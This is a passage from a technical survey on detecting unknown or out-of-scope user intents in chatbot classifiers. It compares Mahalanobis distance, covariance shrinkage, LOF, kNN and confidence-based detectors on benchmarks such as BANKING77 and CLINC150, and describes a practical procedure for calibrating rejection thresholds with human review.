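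MDF (Mahalanobis distance as features) shows how misleading open F1 can be without this baseline. Xu, Ren and colleagues designed it for unlabelled text, so it has no class means. MDF computes one mean and one covariance matrix from all the known data for each of BERT's 12 layers. A one-class support vector machine then learns a weight for each layer's distance and a threshold for the weighted sum.

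Zhang, Xu and colleagues adapted MDF to intent detection. They first trained BERT on the intent labels, and they gave the support vector machine a kernel that allows a curved boundary around the training distances, which can exclude unusually small distances as well as large ones. They set the machine's main parameter to 0.1, which allows about a tenth of the training sentences to fall outside the boundary.

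| BANKING77 | 25% known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything, open F1 | 86 | 67 | 40 |
| MDF, open F1 | 85.70 | 57.72 | 33.43 |
| ADB, open F1 | 85.05 | 79.43 | 67.34 |
| MDF, known F1 | 44.80 | 64.27 | 75.47 |

MDF's open F1 never beats the score for rejecting everything. It drops 52 points, from 85.70 to 33.43, mostly because of the test mix, since the score for rejecting everything falls by 46 points over the same range. ADB's open F1 also falls, by 18 points, but it goes from 1 point below that baseline to 28 points above it.

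MDF's accuracy was 77.17 percent with a quarter of the intents known and 64.59 percent with three quarters known. If the classifier labels 95 percent of the accepted known sentences correctly, the accuracy and open F1 imply that MDF rejected about 56 percent of known sentences and 89 percent of unknown ones with a quarter of the intents known, and about 21 and 33 percent with three quarters known. If the classifier labels all of them correctly, the figures are 64 and 91 percent with a quarter known, and 26 and 36 percent with three quarters known. Under either assumption, MDF rejected well over the tenth of known sentences that its setting suggests.

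The bias in training distances could explain this. A quarter of BANKING77's intents have about 2,200 training sentences in total and three quarters have about 6,800, the two cases calculated earlier. The distances of new sentences are inflated much more with 2,200 training sentences, and MDF also rejected the most known sentences in that case. Zhang, Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

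This version of MDF detects unknown intents poorly at its published setting. With three quarters of the intents known, it rejected unknown sentences only about one and a half times as often as known ones. These results don't show how well its distances rank sentences, because F1 at one cut-off doesn't determine F1 at another. They are even weaker evidence about the class-based Mahalanobis distance, which uses intent labels and only one layer.

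### Choosing a threshold in practice

A threshold set on known data can limit how many valid requests an assistant rejects, but measuring how many unknown requests it accepts requires real traffic. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore combine a detector with human review. Experts label every rejected input and a small random share of the accepted ones. If that share is one in ten, each unknown input found among them counts as ten in the estimate. The system starts by sending everything to the experts and relaxes the threshold only when the labels are enough to conclude with confidence that it would accept at most, say, 5 percent of unknown inputs.

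The guarantee holds if the inputs do not change over time, and the waiting time grows as unknown inputs become rarer. *ASAT* (2025) extends the idea by updating the score as well as the threshold, and likewise assumes stable unknown inputs and correct labels. A chatbot team can rarely label every rejection, but a sample gives usable estimates:

1. Hold out known sentences that played no part in training the classifier or fitting the detector. Logged requests are better than crowdsourced ones. With 500 sentences and a 5 percent limit, the true rejection rate will usually be within about two points of the target.
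2. Decide what share of valid requests the assistant can afford to reject, and compute the conformal threshold for it.
3. Check the rejection rate of each intent on the held-out sentences. If one intent loses far more than the others, collect more varied training examples for it or give it a looser cut-off.
4. Run the detector on live traffic, and have people label a random sample of rejected sentences and a random sample of accepted ones. Rejected sentences alone reveal the precision but not the number of unknown requests that got through.
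5. Scale the samples up to the full traffic. Suppose the detector rejects 900 of 10,000 sentences. Reviewers label 100 of the rejected ones and find 45 unknown, which stand for 405. They label 200 of the accepted ones and find 4 unknown, which stand for 182. The detector has then caught about 69 percent of unknown requests and rejected about 5.3 percent of known ones, with a precision of 45 percent.
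6. Allow for chance in the small counts. Four out of 200 is compatible with anything from about 50 to 460 missed requests, so the true catch rate could be anywhere from 47 to 89 percent. Labelling more of the accepted sentences that score just below the threshold, and giving each a correspondingly smaller weight, narrows the range where it matters.
7. Decide how many wrongly rejected customers are as bad as one wrongly answered one. Use the weighted labels to compute the total cost at several thresholds, and move to the cheapest.
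8. Keep a small random sample of accepted sentences under review, and recalibrate whenever the classifier, the list of intents or the traffic changes. If reviewers find many more valid requests among the rejected ones than the limit allows, add those requests to the calibration set along with a matching sample of accepted ones.

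## What happens when there are only a few examples per intent?

With five or ten examples per intent, the plain Mahalanobis distance can do much worse than MSP, and LOF can reject almost no sentences. New assistants often start with this little data because they have no users yet and someone has to write every example. Better estimates of the covariance matrix restore most of the Mahalanobis distance's lost performance, while LOF needs more training points.

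### Why 60 sentences are too few for a covariance matrix

A covariance matrix for 768 features is symmetric, so it has 768 × 769 / 2 = 295,296 distinct entries. Five examples for each of the 12 intents in ROSTD make 60 sentences, which contain only 60 × 768 = 46,080 feature values.

After the developer subtracts the overall mean, 60 vectors with 768 dimensions span at most 59 directions, and the estimated variance in the other 709 is 0. The covariance matrix therefore has no inverse, which the Mahalanobis distance needs because it divides by the variance in each direction. The usual substitute is the pseudoinverse, which divides by the variance where it is positive and gives every other direction a weight of 0, so the detector ignores any deviation there. This is a serious loss with a fine-tuned encoder, because unknown sentences stand out mainly where known sentences hardly vary. The variance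 estimates in the remaining 59 directions are also unreliable, and one that is too small by chance inflates every score along its direction.

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared detectors for image classifiers on 16 pairs of known and unknown image collections. The Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than MSP on 14 pairs with all the training data, but on only 7 with a tenth of it. It beat ODIN, a refinement of MSP that softens the probabilities and slightly alters the image, on 12 pairs with all the data and on 3 with a tenth. The researchers suspected that the covariance estimate was the cause but did not test that directly.

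In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault of Amazon fine-tuned RoBERTa on five ROSTD sentences per intent, then kept the network fixed and computed the covariance from samples of different sizes. The paper appeared on arXiv in September 2026, but it has a 2023 copyright line and there is a camera-ready copy labelled AAAI-23, so the experiments are older.

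| Sentences used for the covariance | AUROC, percent | Known sentences rejected when catching 95% of unknown ones |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 84.98 | 37.95 |
| about 30,000 | 98.92 | 4.07 |

The features from five examples per intent were therefore good enough to separate known from unknown sentences, but the poor covariance estimate hid this. Training on the full data raised the AUROC only slightly further, to 99.8 percent.

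Talur and colleagues attribute the poor result partly to the matrix having no inverse. But their AUROC rose steeply up to about 400 sentences and only modestly after that, and a matrix estimated from 400 sentences still has no inverse, because it has no variance in at least 369 directions. The detector seems to need enough sentences to cover the directions in which known sentences vary substantially, rather than an invertible matrix. The larger samples also had the advantage that nearly all their sentences were new to the network. Training had already pulled the 60 training sentences close to their class means, so they understate the normal spread. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

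### Three ways to repair the matrix

A developer who has only the 60 sentences can still replace the estimate Σ_m with a more stable one.

- **Diagonal covariance**, which Talur and colleagues call the Van Ness estimator, keeps the variance of each feature and sets all the correlations to zero:

  Σ = β × diag(Σ_m)

- **Shrinkage** mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix I. The multiple is the average variance, which is the trace of Σ_m (the sum of its diagonal) divided by the number of features m:

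  Σ = (1 − α) Σ_m + α × (trace(Σ_m) / m) × I

- **Ledoit-Wolf** uses the same formula but computes α from the data, choosing the value that minimises the expected squared error against the true covariance. In essence, α is the sampling error of Σ_m relative to its distance from the identity-based target, so noisier data lead to more shrinkage.

The scale β multiplies the whole matrix, so it cannot change how a detector ranks sentences. Talur and colleagues set β to 1 and fixed α at 0.1.

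As a two-dimensional example of shrinkage, suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0) and two training sentences at (2, 2) and (−2, −2). All four entries of Σ_m are 4. The variance is 8 along the line through the two sentences and 0 perpendicular to it, for an average of 4. With α = 0.1, shrinkage leaves the diagonal entries at 4 and lowers the off-diagonal entries to 3.6. The variances become 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6 along the line and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 perpendicular to it.

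| Squared distance from the mean | Pseudoinverse | Diagonal | Shrinkage, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sentence at (2, 2) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| Test sentence at (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Test sentence at (3, −3) | 0.00 | 4.50 | 45.00 |

The sentence at (3, −3) lies far from both training sentences, but the pseudoinverse gives it the lowest possible outlier score. Shrinkage gives it by far the highest score. Increasing α lowers this score to 9 at α = 0.5 and 4.5 at α = 1, where it is the Euclidean distance on a different scale. Shrinkage is therefore a compromise between Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance.

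### What the repairs gain

The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over the 20 training samples that Talur and colleagues drew for each setting. ROSTD-coarse merges the 12 intents of ROSTD into 3, and SNIPS has 5 known intents and 2 hidden ones.

| Data set, examples per intent | Sentences | Plain Mahalanobis | Diagonal | Shrinkage | Energy | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD-coarse, 5 | 15 | 71.39 | 94.79 | 94.94 | 93.43 | 92.96 |
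| SNIPS, 5 | 25 | 76.63 | 90.46 | 90.23 | 88.92 | 89.27 |
| ROSTD, 5 | 60 | 85.13 | 93.87 | 94.39 | 93.92 | 92.13 |
| CLINC150, 5 | 750 | 94.34 | 94.42 | 94.84 | 94.95 | 94.08 |
| ROSTD-coarse, 10 | 30 | 87.23 | 95.99 | 96.48 | 95.35 | 94.58 |
| SNIPS, 10 | 50 | 85.27 | 90.57 | 90.68 | 89.75 | 89.27 |
| ROSTD, 10 | 120 | 94.44 | 96.79 | 97.37 | 96.98 | 95.32 |
| CLINC150, 10 | 1,500 | 96.07 | 95.73 | 96.05 | 95.99 | 95.25 |

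The gain from shrinkage depends mostly on the total number of sentences, falling from 23.6 points with 15 sentences to zero with 1,500. Ledoit-Wolf came within 0.1 points of the fixed α in every row, so computing α from the data made no practical difference. The diagonal matrix did almost as well, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from giving every direction some variance.

With shrinkage, the Mahalanobis distance is much better than without it, but only slightly better than simpler scores such as energy and MSP. It beat energy by 0.4 to 1.5 points on ROSTD, ROSTD-coarse and SNIPS, where results typically varied by 1 to 5 points between runs. On CLINC150 it practically tied with energy, and MSP was less than a point behind. These results support always using shrinkage with the Mahalanobis distance when data are scarce, but they give weaker support for choosing it over energy,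 which needs no covariance estimate.

#### Which mean did the researchers subtract?

The covariance formula printed in Talur et al. subtracts one overall mean from every sentence, while their score measures distance to the class means. Podolskiy et al. and Xu et al. use the class means for both. Subtracting the overall mean adds the spread between classes to the covariance. In the earlier example with two classes on a line, the shared within-class variance is 0.631 and the overall variance is 19.3. With one feature, using the overall covariance only rescales the scores, but with many features it gives less weight to the directions that separate the intents.

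Talur and colleagues do not state whether they subtracted the overall mean or the class means. They probably subtracted the overall mean, because they give the matrix's maximum rank (the number of directions it can cover) as n − 1 for n sentences, whereas subtracting K class means would leave at most n − K. Only their code could settle this. A developer who uses class means should check that α = 0.1 still works well.

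#### Shrinking or cutting

*ReMaD* (2026) instead keeps only the k highest-variance principal components of the covariance. This is meant to stop the Mahalanobis distance from magnifying noise in the low-variance directions, since known data may span only a small part of the feature space. By contrast, shrinkage with a small α gives these directions a large weight. With 60 sentences and α = 0.1, a deviation in a direction the sentences don't cover counts about 118 times as much as an equal one in an average direction they do cover.

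The two approaches suit different encoders. *ReMaD* adapts the distance without fine-tuning the encoder. In a fine-tuned encoder, the low-variance directions carry much of the signal, so removing them would be a mistake for a typical intent classifier.

### Avoiding the covariance or the class means

Podolskiy and colleagues trained on 10, 25, 50 and 100 percent of CLINC150. The marginal distance, which uses one mean for all the data, and the partial distance, which skips the strongest components, were more stable than the original as the data shrank. One reason may be that class means are noisy too. If the covariance were known exactly, a known sentence's squared distance to a class mean estimated from N_c examples would average

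m × (1 + 1 / N_c)

With 768 features and a known covariance, the expected squared Mahalanobis distance from a new sentence to the mean of its own intent is about 776 when that mean is estimated from 100 examples and 922 when it is estimated from five. The marginal distance uses only one mean, estimated from all the training sentences.

Podolskiy and colleagues concluded that the Mahalanobis distance needs less data than MSP, while Talur and colleagues found that it failed with 15 to 60 sentences. The results differ because even 10 percent of CLINC150 is 1,500 sentences, which is enough for an invertible covariance matrix.

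Tajwar and colleagues avoided the covariance. Their score, POD, is the smallest average squared Euclidean distance from the input to the examples of any class. For each class, this average equals the squared distance to the class mean plus the average spread of the class, so POD resembles Euclidean distance with a penalty for classes whose examples are spread out. With a tenth of the image data, POD beat the Mahalanobis distance on 10 of 16 pairs, but ODIN beat POD on 13.

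### LOF runs out of neighbours

LOF needs no covariance matrix, but it needs enough neighbours in each class. When Xu and colleagues cut the training data to as little as 20 percent, GDA with the Mahalanobis distance kept a large lead over LOF. This is consistent with the collapse that Talur and colleagues found, because Xu and colleagues' LSTM had far fewer features than RoBERTa, and even a fifth of their smallest data set is hundreds of sentences.

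Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tested the methods on BERT with 20 percent of the labelled data. The accuracy of the three methods that use LOF dropped sharply on all three data sets. MDF was also sensitive to the reduction, and ADB was less affected. MSP and DOC often did better with less data. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest that a poorly trained classifier is less confident, so more unknown sentences fall below the threshold. If so, the improvement is a side effect of the fixed threshold rather than better detection.

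*A Closer Look at Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Intent Detection* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2022) also uses BERT, with as few as five examples per intent. It reports F1 averaged over all classes and F1 averaged over the known intents. When 38 of CLINC150's 150 intents are known, there are 39 classes including the open class, so open F1 is 39 times the first average minus 38 times the second. For ADB this gives 86, which matches the separately reported 86.3.

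| CLINC150, 25% of intents known | Known F1, 5 examples | Open F1, 5 examples | Known F1, 10 examples | Open F1, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, cut-off 0.5 | 38.9 | 89 | 53.8 | 76 |
| LOF, softmax loss | 34.7 | 7 | 64.6 | 83 |
| ADB | 52.2 | 86 | 67.5 | 89 |

With five examples per intent, LOF accepted nearly everything, while MSP and ADB rejected many valid requests. MSP and ADB still had high open F1 scores, but rejecting every sentence would score 89 here. Zhan and colleagues explain that a few examples cover only part of an intent, so the detector draws its boundary too tightly and real requests fall outside it.

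LOF probably fails because each training sentence has too few neighbours from its own intent. With five examples per intent, a sentence has only four others from its own intent, far fewer than the recommended minimum k of 10, so its neighbourhood includes sentences from other intents and LOF values move towards 1. The recovery at ten examples is harder to explain, since each sentence still has only nine others from its own intent.

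Zhan and colleagues' remedy supports the explanation. They train a small network to restore feature vectors after random entries have been dropped, then use it to generate variants of each real example. When they gave these extra vectors to SEG, which also detects with LOF, its F1 over all classes rose from 36.1 to 64.3, and its implied open F1 rose from 6 to 87. Their full method also trains an extra unknown class on mixtures of different intents. With five examples, it scored 62.2 over all classes, against 53.1 for ADB, but it isn't post-hoc.

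Another option is to borrow knowledge from a different task. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) starts from a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With ten examples per intent, it performed competitively with classifiers trained on 50 examples or the full data. Zhang, Xu and colleagues object that the method builds and compares so many sentence pairs that it becomes too slow to train and use with more data.

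### Why more intents make rejection harder

Talur and colleagues trained on subsets of CLINC150's intents, with ten examples each, and found that detection got worse overall as the number of intents grew. The plain covariance estimate for the Mahalanobis distance did catch up with the shrinkage estimate, as expected, since each added intent brings more sentences for estimating the shared covariance.

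This happens because the score uses the minimum distance to any class mean. A known sentence is usually closest to its own class mean, and adding intents hardly changes that distance. An unknown sentence becomes more likely to be close to some class mean as more are added. Suppose its distances to the class means average 28 and vary independently with a standard deviation of 3. The nearest of 3 means would typically be about 25.5 away, the nearest of 20 about 22.4, and the nearest of 150 about 20. Talur and colleagues measured a steeper decline, with the distance from an unknown sentence to the nearest class mean falling by 20 percent between 3 and 20 known intents. With all 150, the average distance between known and unknown sentences was 37 percent shorter.

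They also suggest that when there are more known sentences, more of them fall near the boundary. This is less convincing, because they measured the share of unknown sentences accepted when the detector accepts 95 percent of known ones, and that share does not depend on the number of known sentences.

Xu and colleagues saw open F1 fall as the known-class ratio rose and attributed this to overlap in meaning between known and unknown intents. Part of the fall comes from the metric itself, because open F1 drops for any detector when unknown sentences make up less of the test set. The CLINC150 subsets avoid this problem because the measure used on them does not depend on the mix of known and unknown sentences.

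Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) attribute the decline to treating detection as a classification task with many classes. Their detector instead gives each intent several centres and learns boundaries around the known data. Boundaries don't remove the difficulty, because each added intent still creates a new region where the detector accepts sentences. A threshold chosen for 20 intents will therefore usually accept more unknown requests once the assistant supports 150.

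## Which unknown intents still get through?

The unknown requests that get past a good detector mostly concern the assistant's own subject. A banking assistant will usually reject a question about a TV show, but it may answer a question about when a bill is due by giving the bill's balance. Detectors also tend to miss sentences that combine a supported request with an unsupported one.

A request can share a word with a known intent and still be unrelated to it. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (Qian, Qi and colleagues, 2023), which describes the detector IBM runs for its customers' virtual assistants, gives the example of an assistant that sells mobile phones. A sentence about a galaxy of gas and dust is unrelated to the assistant's work, while a question about the latest Galaxy model is on topic but may still be unsupported.

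### Two test sets with related intents

CLINC150's collected unknown sentences hardly ever concern banking or credit cards, so Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues built two test sets that include related requests.

CLINC-Single-Domain-OOS treats the banking and credit-card domains of CLINC150 as two separate assistants. Each domain has 15 intents. The researchers kept ten as known and hid five, chosen because they resemble some of the ten. In banking, for example, they hid "bill due" and "freeze account" and kept "bill balance" and "account blocked".

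BANKING77-OOS holds out 27 randomly chosen intents from the 77 in BANKING77. Because every intent concerns banking, some held-out intents are similar to known ones. For example, "topping up by card" is held out, while "top-up failed" is known. In both test sets, CLINC150's collected sentences serve as the unrelated requests.

The researchers fine-tuned several encoders on a few examples per known intent and rejected sentences with a low maximum softmax probability (MSP). They tuned the cut-off separately for related and unrelated requests. The table gives the results in percent for RoBERTa, the best encoder overall.

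| Test | Known requests labelled correctly | Unknown requests caught | Precision of rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77-OOS, 5 examples, related | 43.0 | 83.1 | 46.3 |
| BANKING77-OOS, 5 examples, unrelated | 62.1 | 93.9 | 68.7 |
| BANKING77-OOS, 10 examples, related | 59.7 | 79.1 | 55.8 |
| BANKING77-OOS, 10 examples, unrelated | 70.3 | 94.0 | 73.3 |
| CLINC banking, 5 examples, related | 83.8 | 78.4 | 78.6 |
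| CLINC banking, 5 examples, unrelated | 83.8 | 97.0 | 92.9 |

With five examples per intent and related unknown requests, the system's rejections on BANKING77-OOS had a precision of 46.3 percent, so more than half of the sentences it rejected were valid. This is a small improvement on rejecting everything, which would give a precision of about 35 percent. Judging from these figures, the system rejected about 52 percent of valid requests in the related test and 21 percent in the unrelated one.

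Related and unrelated requests each make up about a third of their respective BANKING77-OOS tests, so their precision figures are comparable. In the CLINC banking tests, related requests make up 41 percent of their test and unrelated ones 67 percent of theirs. This difference accounts for part of the 14-point gap in precision there.

With the full training set, RoBERTa still confused hidden intents with particular known ones, and it was more confident about the hidden ones than after training on five examples per intent. Shared keywords explain only some of the confusion. When the researchers blanked out the shared words, as in the water-bill question described earlier, the classifier still mixed up most of the confusing pairs.

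Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues tested only softmax confidence, so their results do not show how LOF, Mahalanobis distance or kNN distance would do on these splits. The closest comparison is a test on BANKING77 with other intents hidden, where the Mahalanobis detector in *SCOPE* caught only 18 percent of the hidden requests.

### Feature distances on related classes

Detectors based on feature distances can do badly when an unknown class closely resembles a known one. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on the 20 Newsgroups collection without the posts about Mac hardware, then used those posts as the unknown class. The training data still included a similar group on PC hardware. The AUROC was 51.4 percent for Mahalanobis distance and 57.1 percent for kNN distance, both close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

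A simple linear classifier that Balachandran trained on the same features, with labels for known and unknown posts, reached about 91 percent. The features therefore captured much of the difference between the two groups, but fitting a detector only to known posts could not identify which direction mattered. In a wider set of experiments, LOF also fell short of the supervised classifier.

Low scores on related classes can also come from a badly built test. Balachandran first encountered this problem on a collection of scanned documents, where the supposedly unknown class, memos, was in the training data. Mahalanobis distance scored 55.5 percent, then 93.7 percent after Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model.

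When a test has this fault, the supervised classifier separates the class almost perfectly, because the network learned it in training, while the detectors score near chance. A rule based on this pattern flagged 18 of 20 image tests that Balachandran had deliberately contaminated and 1 of 32 clean ones. It did not flag the Mac hardware test, so the low scores there seem to reflect real difficulty.

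#### The 2023 text-classification benchmark

Baran and colleagues compared eight post-hoc detectors on text in 2023. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on news headlines from seven categories and tested it on texts increasingly unlike those headlines. The table shows four of the eight detectors. ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines information from the features and the logits.

| Unknown texts, AUROC in percent | MSP | Energy | ViM | kNN distance |
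|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines from ten other categories | 74.2 | 77.6 | 79.9 | 80.1 |
| Tweets on similar topics | 74.8 | 84.8 | 89.2 | 92.9 |
| Short film reviews | 84.2 | 92.6 | 96.0 | 96.4 |
| Long film reviews | 96.6 | 99.6 | 90.6 | 99.8 |
| Texts in other languages | 95.1 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 99.6 |

kNN distance led in every row, but the benchmark included neither LOF nor Mahalanobis distance, so it does not rank them. The closeness of the unknown texts mattered more than the detector. Replacing MSP with kNN distance added 6 points on headlines from other categories. For kNN distance, the gap between those headlines and long film reviews was 20 points. Length makes the long reviews easy to spot, since they average 231 words and the headlines 10.

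In a second test, Baran and colleagues trained on newsgroup posts about one of three broad subjects (computing, politics or sport) and treated the other two as unknown. ViM scored between 97.3 and 98.6 percent, and kNN distance between 95.3 and 97.6. The posts come from the same collection that Balachandran used, but it is much easier to tell a computing post from a sports post than a Mac hardware post from other computing posts.

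Baran and colleagues also made nonsense headlines by drawing random words from the known categories. kNN distance separated these from real headlines with an AUROC of only 67.6 percent. They conclude that the encoder still behaves much like a model that counts words, which makes it harder to tell supported and unsupported requests apart when they use nearly the same words.

### Requests that differ in one detail

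Podolskiy and colleagues examined the errors that remained with their best system, RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance. CLINC150's "text" intent covers only sending a text message, but the detector also accepted requests to read one. If no other known intent concerns text messages, the classifier does not have to distinguish sending from reading during training, so the two requests can end up with similar features. Similarly, an out-of-scope question about Jennifer Aniston's age was assigned to the intent for asking how old the assistant is.

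Podolskiy and colleagues found the same problem with the similar SNIPS intents for film screenings and creative works. When one is known and the other is hidden, the classifier does not learn from the known intents how to tell the two apart. With five of seven intents known, a random draw splits a given pair in this way 48 percent of the time. An average over ten draws therefore mixes easy and hard problems, and two studies that happen to draw different numbers of hard ones will report different averages.

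Podolskiy and colleagues traced some errors on ROSTD to test sentences that express known intents in different words from the training sentences. More varied training examples would fix these errors, but more examples of sending a text message would do little to help the detector reject requests to read one.

### Wrong labels

Some apparent errors are correct decisions. Podolskiy and colleagues found that mislabelled sentences caused the worst errors on CLINC150. For example, a request for today's weather forecast is labelled out-of-scope even though "weather" is a known intent, so a detector that correctly accepts it is marked wrong.

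A few such sentences are enough to matter when scores are close to the maximum. A mislabelled sentence of this kind scores like a known one, so it beats a random known sentence only half the time. If a share e of the unknown test sentences are mislabelled, a perfect detector's AUROC is

1 − e / 2

RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance scored 98.4 percent on CLINC150. If 3.2 percent of the unknown sentences were mislabelled, a perfect detector would get the same score. Podolskiy and colleagues do not count the mislabelled sentences, but that rate is plausible. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimate in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* that at least 3.3 percent of labels are wrong on average in ten widely used test sets. Differences of a few tenths of a point between detectors on CLINC150 therefore mean little.

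BANKING77 may have more errors. In *Label Errors in BANKING77*, Ying and Thomas (2022) used two automated methods to flag over 1,400 of the 10,003 training sentences, or 14 percent, as possibly mislabelled. Automated flags overstate the problem, because when Northcutt and colleagues had people check the sentences and images their method flagged, only 51 percent were wrong. At that rate, about 7 percent of BANKING77's training labels would be wrong.

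Suppose the test labels are equally unreliable and half the intents are known. A wrong label affects a detector's score only if one of the true and labelled intents is known and the other is hidden, which happens about half the time. About 3.5 percent of the test sentences would then be wrongly marked as known or hidden, and a perfect detector would have an AUROC and an open F1 of about 96.5. The best detectors on BANKING77 score far lower. ADB's open F1 is 79.4 with half the intents known, so label errors would explain only a small part of its shortfall.

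Wrong training labels can also let unknown intents through. BANKING77 has about 130 training sentences per intent. With 7 percent mislabelled, four or five sentences from each hidden intent would be in the training data under a known label. A kNN detector that uses the five nearest sentences could then accept a hidden request as familiar because most of its neighbours are these mislabelled sentences. Mahalanobis distance should be less affected, because a few stray sentences barely move a class mean. None of these studies tested this.

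### Two requests in one sentence

Most detectors assume that a sentence has one intent. *Towards Multi-label Unknown Intent Detection* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cites an internal Amazon data set in which 52 percent of the sentences have several. In one example, a customer wants to stay at a particular hotel and also asks about local attractions. If the assistant handles only hotels, a detector that looks for the best-matching known intent accepts the whole sentence because of the first request, and the second goes unanswered.

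Their method, AIK (short for "all intents known"), counts the intents.

1. A small network predicts the number of intents in the sentence, r.
2. For each known intent c, the system computes a separate feature vector from the words most relevant to c, then the Mahalanobis distance d_c from that vector to the intent's mean.
3. The outlier score is the r-th smallest of these distances.

Suppose a sentence's distances to three known hotel intents are 5, 80 and 95. If the sentence has one intent, the score is 5 and the system accepts it. If it has two, the score is 80, because only one of them matches a known intent, and the system rejects the sentence.

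The table gives the AUROC in percent for sentences with only unknown intents and for sentences with both known and unknown intents. MixSNIPS joins requests from SNIPS into longer sentences, and MultiWOZ 2.3 contains dialogues about services such as hotels. "Largest logit" scores a sentence by its best-matching known intent.

| | MixSNIPS, only unknown | MixSNIPS, mixed | MultiWOZ, only unknown | MultiWOZ, mixed |
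|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 92.5 | 58.7 | 89.7 | 79.3 |
| Energy | 93.4 | 59.8 | 89.6 | 79.1 |
| LOF | 93.1 | 92.7 | 80.8 | 75.8 |
| AIK | 96.8 | 96.1 | 92.3 | 86.2 |

On MixSNIPS sentences that combine a known and an unknown intent, the scores based on logits did little better than guessing, while LOF's performance barely dropped. LOF uses one vector for the whole sentence, and the known half apparently did not move that vector close enough to the training data for the sentence to pass as known. On MultiWOZ, which has 52 known intents instead of 3, LOF was the weakest of the four methods. The MultiWOZ results for mixed sentences are less certain because its test sets contain only about 64 of them on average.

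AIK depends on correctly counting the intents in a sentence. If it counts one intent in a sentence that has two, it uses only the best match and makes the same mistake as the other detectors. The count was correct for 83 percent of unknown sentences in MixSNIPS but only 54 percent in MultiWOZ. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that words such as "and" reveal the number of intents in MixSNIPS, where sentences are joined artificially. Supplying the true count on MultiWOZ raised the AUROC on mixed sentences from 86.2 to 94.5.

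AIK trains the encoder with its own losses and needs training sentences labelled with all their intents, so it is not post-hoc. The LOF results are more useful to a team with an ordinary classifier, though they support using LOF on mixed sentences only when there are few known intents.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as new

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no adjustment to these detectors can make them reliable. The detectors measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, but the developer wants to know whether the input belongs to a class outside the training data. A detector can therefore accept an unsupported request because its features are familiar, or reject a supported request because its unusual wording produces unfamiliar features.

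To demonstrate the first case, they trained a network to recognise images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A network can tell cats from trucks without learning what separates cats from dogs, and the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7 percent. Detectors fail in the same way on requests to read a text message. The second case matches a result in *SCOPE*, where a Mahalanobis detector rejected every paraphrased BANKING77 request, although the intents had not changed.

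Even a perfect model of the known data would not solve the problem. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is unknown depends on the ratio

p(x | unknown) / p(x | known)

and a detector fitted only to known data estimates just the denominator. Li, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with known data that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown data with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that scores each point by its distance from 0 uses exactly the right model of the known data, and its AUROC works out at 85.5 percent. A detector that simply treats larger values as more suspicious reaches 92.1 percent. It does better because it uses the fact that the unknown points lie to the right, which nothing in the known data reveals.

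Real features have hundreds of directions, which leaves far more room for error. On image models trained on ImageNet, Li, Lu and colleagues kept only the most useful principal components, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But they needed unknown images to find those components, and the components that worked best for one collection of unknown images made detection worse on others.

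Scores based on the classifier's confidence also have a flaw, because a known input can be ambiguous between two known classes. Qian and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks to speak to an agent about a retirement account. Both "agent" and "retirement account" are known intents, and a classifier that splits its probability between them assigns low confidence to a valid request.

There is less evidence from text. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that confidence scores accepted more than 90 percent of the examples from two other collections. One of these, SNLI, uses the same three labels as the training data, so accepting its examples is arguably correct, and we can learn little about unknown intents from this result.

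#### How much the objection costs in practice

The objection is right about what the detectors measure, but the size of the resulting error varies. Balachandran compared the best detector with a supervised classifier on text, images and documents. The supervised classifier led by 2 to 10 points of AUROC in most tests with related classes, by 29 points on Mac hardware, and by almost nothing on the easiest image test. An earlier version of the study reported that the gap grows as the unknown class gets closer to the known ones. Balachandran withdrew that claim after measuring closeness independently of the detectors and finding almost no correlation. A developer therefore has to measure the gap, rather than predict it from how similar two intents look.

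Training on more classes should help, because the network then has to learn more distinctions. Li, Lu and colleagues recommend pretraining on many classes for this reason, though the largest image model they tested still left more than 5 percent of errors that no score on its features could remove. For intents, Talur and colleagues measured an opposing effect, in which each added intent brings some known class closer to the unknown sentences.

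The most direct solution is to give the classifier an extra class for unknown requests, so that it learns to tell them apart from known ones. Li, Lu and colleagues found that this works only when the unknown examples in training resemble those the classifier later encounters. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It then recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

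Qian and colleagues found the same pattern on intents. They compared an extra class with a detector that lowers the classifier's confidence as the cosine distance to the nearest training sentence grows. Both systems trained on labelled examples of related unsupported requests and almost no unrelated ones.

| Unknown requests caught, percent | Extra class | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|
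| Related requests, of the kinds seen in training | 92.8 | 80.8 |
| Unrelated requests | 32.7 | 71.4 |

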